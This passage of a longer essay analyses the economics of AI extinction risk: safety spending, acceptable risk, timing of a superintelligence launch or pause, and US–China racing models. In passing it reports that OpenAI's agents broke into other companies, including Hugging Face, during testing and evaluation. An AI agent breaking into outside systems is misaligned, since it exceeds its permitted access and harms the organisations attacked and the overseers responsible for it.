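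The rule is only a starting point, because the effectiveness of safety spending changes with the amount spent. Jones therefore built a fuller model, in which the risk is 1% without any safety spending and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half the risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that reducible risk, bringing the total down to 0.75%. The main results are the same in the January draft and the March version, released through the National Bureau of Economic Research.

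| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP each year for ten years |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a 1% risk | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Spending nothing on safety is best when even the first dollar brings less benefit than a dollar of consumption. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar brings roughly three times as much benefit. The best amount therefore falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across them. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third.

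These percentages look too high on Jones's own figures. Ten years of spending at 15.8% would cost each person about $88,000 in lost consumption. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The problem appears to be the units, because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but weighs it against a ten-year sacrifice as if that lasted one year.

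If ten years of spending counts as ten years, the same formulas give zero for every row of the table except the last, where they give about 5%. Spending 8.3% of GDP would be best only if the risk were 5%, and 15.8% only if it were 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His case for very large spending therefore holds for people who accept those estimates, but not for people who put the risk at 1%, unless safety spending works better than he assumes.

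Safety spending probably does work better than Jones's baseline assumes, at least at first, because the first few billion dollars could go to the most promising work. In that baseline, cutting the risk by a quarter of a percentage point takes about $32 trillion, but nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys. Spending $10 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to Americans by 0.0003 percentage points, or about one in 340,000.

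Spending hundreds of billions well would be harder. At $1 million per researcher, 1% of GDP would pay for 320,000 people, far more than the field could hire. Some of the money could, however, buy computing power for AI agents that do safety research. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't give an exact figure but the right one is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", a claim that is easier to defend than any of the percentages.

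### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also compares AI with the pandemic. He estimates that Covid-19 killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be reasonable.

The pandemic shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a small chance of death. But the 4% of GDP given up then is not a good estimate of what safety is worth. Jones admits that there is little reason to think it was the right amount, and that the pandemic was short. Giving up 4% every year for a decade would cost ten times as much. People could also see Covid killing their neighbours, while the danger from AI is still a forecast.

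*Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) estimates that people should have been willing to give up at most 28% of one year's consumption to avoid the pandemic's deaths if the disease killed 0.44% of the population, and at most 41% if it killed 0.81%. The death rate nearly doubles, but the acceptable sacrifice grows by less than half, because each further cut in consumption hurts more when people have less left. Multiplying $10 million by a large risk therefore overstates what people would pay to avoid it.

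### From spending to delay

Jones's model evaluates safety spending rather than delay, although his August 2025 slides list slowing down to invest in safety research as one possible strategy. Applying his method to a delay requires treating the lost income as if people had spent it on safety. The table does this for a one-year delay, using the earlier estimates of lost income over ten years and a population of 340 million.

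| AI's addition to yearly growth | Income lost per person | Fall in extinction risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $940 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 0.5 points | $4,700 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 2.5 points | $23,500 | 0.24 percentage points |

These thresholds are low. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, alignment research during the delay would lower the risk by about four times the highest figure in the table, provided that rivals didn't build the same system.

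The table also leaves out people who die waiting for treatments. If AI would prevent 1% of all deaths, a year's delay would cause as many deaths, on average, as a 0.008-percentage-point rise in extinction risk. If it would prevent 10%, the equivalent rise is 0.08 points, which is more than the income loss in the middle row. Models of the best launch date weigh these losses against the safety gained from each further year.

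### When more income stops mattering

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much risk from AI is worth taking, before he asked how much to spend on reducing it. He assumed that AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as people started using it. The chance of extinction people should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them.

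Economists use a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or curvature, to describe how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to people once their income doubles, and every doubling brings the same gain in satisfaction. With a curvature of 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and each doubling brings half the gain of the one before, so satisfaction approaches a ceiling. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking in Jones's model.

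| Curvature | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In Jones's figures, with a curvature of 2, an average American's satisfaction is 6 on a scale where infinite income would bring 7. Infinite income tomorrow would add only a seventh of the maximum, and ordinary growth would eventually provide about half of that gain. People should therefore refuse any risk above half of one-seventh, or 7.1%, even for unlimited wealth.

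Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way. In the second column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Because people care less about distant years than near ones, the extra century makes the future only about a third more valuable. A 25% chance of losing everything would cancel that gain, since three-quarters of four-thirds is one. Nearly all of the 29% therefore comes from longer life rather than income. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because a person can die of cancer or because of AI, and only the total chance of dying matters.

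Doubling life expectancy is a lot to expect from any technology. The comparison is also between using AI now and never using it, so someone who would accept a 29% risk on those terms should still prefer to wait a year if waiting would make the same AI much safer. Jones notes that delaying until the risk has fallen may be best. According to the business school where he teaches (Stanford GSB, 2024), he does not regard any of his results as predictions or recommendations.

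Growiec and Prettner (2026) found in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the verdict can flip within a plausible range of curvature. ("P(doom)" means the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They compare a world where humans stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over the important decisions. If that AI is aligned, growth jumps to 30% a year, and if it isn't, everyone dies at once. They ask what chance of misalignment a planner who wanted the best for humanity would accept. The table gives their results when the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, followed by a recalculation with a different level of subsistence.

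| Curvature | Value of an extra dollar after income doubles | Largest acceptable risk, as published | With subsistence at $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 62 cents | Anything short of certain extinction | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 50 cents | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 35 cents | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 25 cents | 0.001% | 1.2% |

At a curvature of 0.7, satisfaction grows faster than the planner discounts it, so the benefits of survival add up to infinity and the planner always develops the AI. At a curvature of 2, the planner refuses even a one-in-50,000 risk. Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates of people's curvature are above 1, and conclude that humanity should hold back from developing AI unless it is almost completely safe.

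The smallest risks in the table depend on an odd assumption about poverty. In Growiec and Prettner's formulas, life at subsistence has no value, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. That would make sense only if a person could survive on about a dollar a year. At 47,000 times subsistence, people already have nearly all the satisfaction that income can bring, so they have almost no reason to gamble for more. If subsistence is set at $1,000 a year, the acceptable risk at a curvature of 2 rises a thousandfold, to 1.2%. The conclusion still reverses as curvature rises, but a planner with a curvature of 1.5 would now accept a risk of up to 9%.

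Willingness to take risks with AI can also differ between groups. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the heads of AI companies are unusually willing to take risks, so they could accept gambles that most voters would consider reckless. Jones points out that extra income would benefit poor people more than rich people, so the poor may be more willing to gamble than the average American.

### Waiting to learn

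Going slowly can also be worthwhile because it may let people find out whether a technology is dangerous before they depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their example, this has a 20% chance at the start, and if it is true, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The more capable the technology has become by then, the more harm it does. Industries that have adopted it try to switch back, but half of them can't.

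Each quiet year is mild evidence that no disaster is coming. The 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. An industry should switch as soon as this condition holds:

yearly gain > chance that a disaster is coming × yearly chance that it arrives × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

Suppose a disaster would cause annual harm worth three times an industry's output, and the new technology improves by 2.6% a year while the old one improves by 2%. After 20 years, switching would add 13% to the industry's output but carry an expected loss of 44%. After 40 years, the gain would be 27% and the expected loss 19%. Switching becomes worthwhile after about 35 years. Less dangerous industries switch earlier, and the whole economy has switched after about 40 years.

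If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly because the technology can do more harm when something goes wrong. Most of its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little. When the possible harm is smaller than an industry's output, faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt sooner.

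The 60 years shouldn't be taken literally. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4% a year, so a loss that grows by 3.8% a year keeps most of its present value even when it is decades away. Their formulas stop working if the technology improves by 4% a year or more, and many people expect AI to improve much faster than that.

Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

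In their model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that if people learn only by using it, faster adoption can be better because it reveals the harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can easily switch back. His examples include misinformation and disruption to education, according to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*.

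Both arguments apply to AI, but to different harms. OpenAI discovered during testing, without needing millions of customers, that its agents could break into other companies. But learning how chatbots affect schoolchildren requires some schoolchildren to use them. A trial in a few schools would provide much of the evidence, and the schools could stop if it went badly. Gans's argument doesn't justify risking extinction, because nobody could learn from it.

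Acemoglu and Lensman's model is also about adoption, not development. The new technology keeps improving at the same rate no matter how few industries use it. Their result therefore supports keeping AI out of power grids until people understand it better, but we can't infer much from it about whether companies should train new models more slowly.

### Guesswork about extinction and the value of everyone's life

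All estimates of extinction risk from AI are guesses, because nothing like it has happened before. Growiec and Prettner list estimates ranging from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting AI development). A group of forecasters with strong records put the risk at 0.38%, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts it at 50%. Under Jones's simple rule, LeCun's figure would reduce safety spending from 1.8% of income to less than 0.02%, and Hinton's would raise it to 47%. Good forecasters have practised on questions that resolve within a few years, and AI researchers have no special training in predicting extinction, so neither group's record is enough to establish which estimate is right.

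The value of a statistical life is hard to apply when everyone is at risk together. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans would be worth $3,400 trillion, which is more than 100 times the country's yearly GDP and more than people could ever pay. The $10 million figure is a good guide to what people would pay to avoid small risks, so it works better for cutting risk by 0.05 percentage points, as in the table on delay, than for removing a 10% risk.

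Jones's 2023 model may also set the value of avoiding extinction too low. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise. If one person in ten died, the survivors could rebuild and have children, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later.

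## How long a delay is worth

In Jones's models, people choose how much to spend on safety or how much risk to accept. In other models, they choose the launch date. The most detailed of these are in Bostrom's February 2026 paper on superintelligence and risky surgery. He counts only the interests of people alive now. For them, the main drawback of waiting is that some will die before superintelligence can help them.

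### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the risk of that is x, launching raises life expectancy if:

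(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would be about 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good as life today.

At a 97% risk, life expectancy after the launch would be 42 years, but that figure averages a 97% chance of dying today with a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Very few people would take that gamble. Discussing the paper on the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he didn't mean that such a risk was "acceptable", only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level.

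### When to stop waiting

Developers can also wait and launch later, when safety research has lowered the risk. A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how long that makes sense. Suppose people die at a rate of m a year, the launch risk starts at P and falls at a rate of k a year, and life before the launch doesn't count. After t years the launch risk is R = P × e^(−kt), and a person's chance of living through both the wait and the launch is:

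e^(−mt) × (1 − R)

Waiting a little longer gains kR, the fall in the launch risk. It loses m(1 − R), because some people die who would have survived the launch. Waiting therefore pays until the two are equal, which happens when:

R = m/(k + m)

If people have 40 years left to live, m is 0.025. With k at 0.2 and P at 30%, they should wait until the risk has fallen to 11%, which takes about five years. Bostrom's own formula, which also counts the years before the launch, gives almost the same answer (10.8%, after 5.1 years).

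Some readers objected that Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and he agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". Even if people never died after a successful launch, as the simplified formula assumes, the wait would differ by only a few weeks. But it would change a good deal if people could expect only 60 more years after a launch. His formula would then have them wait about ten and a half years, until the risk was below 4%.

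The death rate Bostrom assumes is a bigger problem. He gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year (62 million people out of 8.2 billion), because most people are young enough to have decades left. At 0.75%, the wait under the simplified formula is almost 11 years, until the risk is 3.6%. The true wait is a little shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, Bostrom's model makes the first ten years of waiting look about three times as deadly as they would be.

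### Fast and slow safety research

The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when every year of life counts equally. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, it uses 31.4 years instead of the paper's 14.3, which is a misprint. Bostrom's formula gives 31.4, and a LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model got the same result.

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
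|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

An early launch is best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If the risk is 50% and research removes 1% of it a year, a year's wait lowers the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so waiting isn't worth it. If research removes 90% a year, nearly all the reduction worth waiting for comes in under two years. The longest delays are worthwhile when research is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. Anthropic's experiments suggest that some alignment research can be done quickly,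 but nobody knows which row of the table applies to the risk of extinction.

Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. First, he discounts future years by 3% a year, which most reduces the value of the distant centuries that make a launch so attractive. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit in the launch-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%.

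Second, he assumes life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more impatient. Third, he assumes each extra year of life is worth somewhat less to a person than the one before, which makes people more careful with the years they already have.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
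| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Each extra year is also worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Bostrom calls the overall pattern robust, because the best delay is usually a few years at most unless the risk is very high. But the best delay in the last column goes from none to 29 years and back to none, so the assumptions matter a great deal when safety research is slow. People would also launch while the risk was still very high, at 18%, 21% and 48% in the bottom row. The 82% of voters who told the AI Policy Institute that companies should first show they can control such a system would be unlikely to accept those odds.

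### Build quickly, then pause

In the models so far, safety research moves at a constant speed. Bostrom thinks it would speed up once developers had built a system capable of superintelligence but not yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with the research. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

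In one of his examples, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. A pause of 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half, and another year would remove only a twentieth of what was left. The best pause is under four months if the risk is 5% when the system is ready, 1.3 years if it is 20%, and just over six years if it is 80%.

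Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it. If the most useful safety research can start only when the system exists, building it sooner brings that research forward. Suppose the system would normally be ready in five years, and safety research until then would remove 5% of a 20% risk each year. Bostrom's best plan is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. People would get superintelligence 3.7 years sooner than on the normal schedule.

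Amodei also wants researchers to use their time when models are advanced enough to learn from, but he thinks they already are. He and Bostrom disagree about how much more researchers could learn from a later system. Bostrom assumed his rates of progress rather than measuring them.

Testing could work better than a pause of fixed length. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they test it each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, this lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, although the average risk rises slightly. People are better off in both scenarios, but only if the developer is willing to act on a failed test.

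The plan also assumes that a finished system does no harm until someone launches it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a pause before deployment could come too late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which a company takes no further risky steps, but its existing AI systems could still cause a disaster in any month. In this model, another month is worthwhile only if the research done in that month reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk the existing systems pose during it. This is easier to achieve if the company gives more computing power to safety research during the pause.

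### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom's models assume that someone can set the launch date, but he lists more than a dozen ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Badly written rules could make companies do paperwork that does not reduce the main risks. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Governments might also need a system of control to enforce a pause, and could use it for other purposes.

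He also worries that a short pause could become permanent. When the launch date arrives, the people in charge may always prefer to wait a little longer, particularly if they are neither old nor ill. He therefore likes a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks a government moratorium could more easily last too long, and a strictly enforced international ban even more easily.

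One LessWrong reader replied that many of the dangers Bostrom lists describe failed pauses, so they are no argument against a successful one. That is true, but governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed. Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of the dangers, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

### If future generations count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered everyone who might ever live and concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. He estimated that if humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so he calculated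 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The same essay says that people who count only existing lives should put more weight on speed. Bostrom's 2026 paper develops that argument, so he hasn't contradicted what he wrote in 2003. He says he left out the interests of future generations to keep the paper from getting even longer, and may never write an analysis that includes them.

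Even on the longer view, people shouldn't wait forever, because something else might destroy humanity first. McAleese divides these other dangers into state risks and step risks. State risks, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, build up the longer people are exposed to them. Step risks come with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology. A well-aligned superintelligence could protect people from both.

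Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the total state risk at about 0.003% a year. At his rate of one percentage point a year, alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk. He writes that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without adding much risk.

New technologies are more dangerous. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other future inventions add up to a risk of about 8% this century, or 0.08% a year if the danger is spread evenly. That risk is an argument for building superintelligence first, so that it can help people survive the other inventions. McAleese doubts that this would lower the total risk, because it would leave less time for alignment research. He would rather slow down all the dangerous technologies together and speed up the protective ones.

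The simplified formula also works for this view if m is the yearly chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity's future. The table uses the earlier example of a 30% launch risk that falls at a rate of 20% a year.

| What people could lose while they wait | Chance of losing it each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 11% | 5 years |
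| Their own lives, at the world's current death rate | 0.75% | 3.6% | 11 years |
| Humanity's future, from new technologies | 0.08% | 0.4% | 22 years |
| Humanity's future, from state risks only | 0.003% | 0.015% | 38 years |

In this example, counting future generations lengthens the wait from 5 or 11 years to a few decades. It doesn't lengthen it to millions of years because research soon removes nearly all the risk.

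The views differ more when safety research is slow. With McAleese's figures, a 50% risk that falls by one point a year, a year's wait in Bostrom's model would do existing people more harm than good. About 2.5% of them would die during the wait, and half of those would have survived a launch. That is a loss of 1.25% against a gain of one point, so they should launch immediately. At the world's current death rate, the loss is under 0.4%, so they should wait. Someone who cares about future generations would compare the one-point gain with a loss of at most 0.08%, and would wait for most of the 50 years that McAleese thought alignment might take.

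### Whose lives count

On LessWrong, many of the objections to Bostrom's paper were that it left out future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that if earlier generations had left out their descendants in the same way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He was also confident that politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, even though no existing person would lose any years of life.

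Bostrom replied that he sees the interests of existing people as only one part of a sensible moral view, and thinks it useful to work out what follows from each part separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than about all possible future people, since they spend far more on present comforts than on climate change or nuclear waste. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show that governments are right. People can also care less about future generations than about themselves without being indifferent to extinction.

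Even a modest concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. The reader who found the misprint also reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%, and people can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

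Bostrom considers what people want for their families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want an earlier one to save their parents, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that people also want the world to continue and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could explain the world to them, and that most people already don't understand the devices they use. He left the wish for the world to continue for a separate analysis. This is a serious gap, because no opposing wish cancels it out.

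People alive today also have conflicting interests. An 80-year-old American has roughly a 6% chance of dying within a year. In the example with a 30% risk, such a person who cared only about living longer would want to launch after little more than a year, when the risk was still 23%. A healthy 30-year-old with the same goal would want to wait about 15 years, until the risk was near 1%. Bostrom says that people who are poor or unhappy should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose. He argues that superintelligence should come sooner if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off.

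That argument depends on the worst-off getting the benefits. If the new treatments reached only one person in ten, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years. In a choice between launching and never launching, launching would still raise the average at a risk of up to 77%, but nine people in ten would run that risk without living any longer. Bostrom notes that people in the leading country, or those who take part in the launch, might gain more than others, but his paper does not examine that question.

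The reader who reran the model also pointed out that killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would have the same effect on average life expectancy as launching with a 97% risk. The killing might even be better for humanity, since the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance, and that his later models are less crude. Still, the example shows that higher life expectancy alone does not justify a launch.

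Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. In the example with the 1.3-year pause, if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause would be almost 15 years, given a 50% risk and a 1.5% annual discount on future years. He doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, though he says progress has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early.

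In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, objects most strongly that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom can disown the conclusions by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies.

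The complaint is partly fair, because Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy but ends the paper with practical advice to move quickly. On LessWrong he answered a similar point by comparing his work to advice that helps a surgical patient weigh the risks before making the final decision. But a patient can refuse surgery, whereas if one company launches superintelligence, everyone bears the risk, including people who said no. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 58% of American voters opposed letting companies build it, and Americans are only about 4% of the people whose consent Häggström wants.

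## What happens if only some developers or countries slow down

A developer that slows down alone makes its own AI safer, but a less careful rival may then build a dangerous system first. The careful developer would lose its lead, and everyone would face much the same risk as before. President Trump and his officials rely on this argument when they refuse to slow AI development, and many people who fear AI also take it seriously.

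### Two kinds of race

Suppose only the US and China can build a very powerful AI, which would bring benefits worth 100 points. If both work at the same speed, each gets 50 points. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing. The table gives each country's average result, first if racing is moderately dangerous and then if it is very dangerous.

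| US | China | Moderate danger: chance of catastrophe | US and China get | Great danger: chance of catastrophe | US and China get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 4% | 48 and 48 | 4% | 48 and 48 |
| Slow | Fast | 20% | 16 and 64 | 50% | 10 and 40 |
| Fast | Slow | 20% | 64 and 16 | 50% | 40 and 10 |
| Fast | Fast | 30% | 35 and 35 | 60% | 20 and 20 |

If the danger is moderate, the US does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 64 points instead of 48 if China slows down, and 35 instead of 16 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 35, although both would have got 48 by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses for the race between AI companies. Trust doesn't solve it, because the US would gain by racing even if it were certain that China would slow down. An agreement holds only if cheating is penalized. In this example, a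 penalty of more than 16 points, such as losing access to chips or markets, would make each country keep its word as long as the other did.

If the danger is great, the US gets only 40 points by racing while China slows down, which is less than it would get by slowing down too. But if China races, the US does better by racing (20 points) than by slowing down alone (10). Each country does best by matching the other, so this is a coordination problem that trust can solve. The US should slow down if it is more than about 56% sure that China will. According to the legal publication Lawfare, AI companies face a similar problem, and no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

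In the example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem once the chance of catastrophe from a single racer exceeds 40%. So whether trust is enough depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. If the US thinks the danger is moderate, it will race even if China thinks the danger is great and is willing to slow down, and China would then have to race too. Good evidence about the danger could do more than any promise to end such a race.

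Real competitors also deal with each other repeatedly. A country that cheats this year can expect its rival to stop cooperating next year, which gives both a reason to keep an agreement. That reason disappears if AI improves itself so quickly that the first country to cheat gains a permanent lead.

### How rivals affect risk-taking

Developers can also choose how careful to be, rather than only whether to race or slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a skill level and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and the chance of avoiding a disaster equals the winner's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

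Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must choose a safety level below s − Δ. It would then get at most s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can safely choose:

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is larger than 1)

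With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would cut the risk to 20%. A country that wants to be careful can therefore try to extend its lead or improve relations with its rival.

The table applies the model's formulas to teams whose skill varies at random between 0 and 1. At this range, a team gains as much from dropping all its safeguards as from rising from the lowest skill to the highest.

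| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5, two teams | Enmity 0.5, five teams | Enmity 1, two teams | Enmity 1, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The risk of disaster rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. It is lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower when teams know everyone's skill than when they know only their own, though the opposite can be true when teams differ more in skill. At an enmity of 1, the risk in the table is the same in both cases.

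These results are a reason not to publicise how close a race is. They don't apply to publishing how careful each developer is, because the teams in the model can't see each other's safeguards or make an agreement about them. In the model, the first team to finish wins everything, which makes cutting corners more tempting than it would be if several companies could succeed.

### The case against slowing alone

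Trump said in September that a US win in AI would help to address the risks, and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some safety measures, but said that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

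These arguments rest on different views of the danger. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) quotes Trump calling the warnings "a hoax" and saying that robots will not take over the world. Someone who believes that would see no benefit in a slowdown even if China joined. Johnson's argument is compatible with an agreement with China, because he objects to losing the lead, not to safety measures.

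Amodei used to share much of this scepticism. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies slowed down, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He preferred to deny them chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build AI more carefully.

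By September Amodei thought the industry had to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. But he still worried about rivals. He argues that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

### How large the lead is

The best downloadable Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American models available to the public. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. At the current rate of progress, the length of tasks that models can handle grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months.

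The gap may be larger in hacking. On 16 October the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later, so the gap may have narrowed since. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, so any remaining gap is partly deliberate.

Neither estimate measures the gap between the laboratories' best models, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and Chinese companies may have some too.

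A lead gives the US some time to be careful before China catches up. The table shows how long the lead would last if American developers slowed down and Chinese developers did not.

| American pace | A three-month lead lasts | A six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 30 months | 60 months |
| 25% slower | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete stop | 3 months | 6 months |

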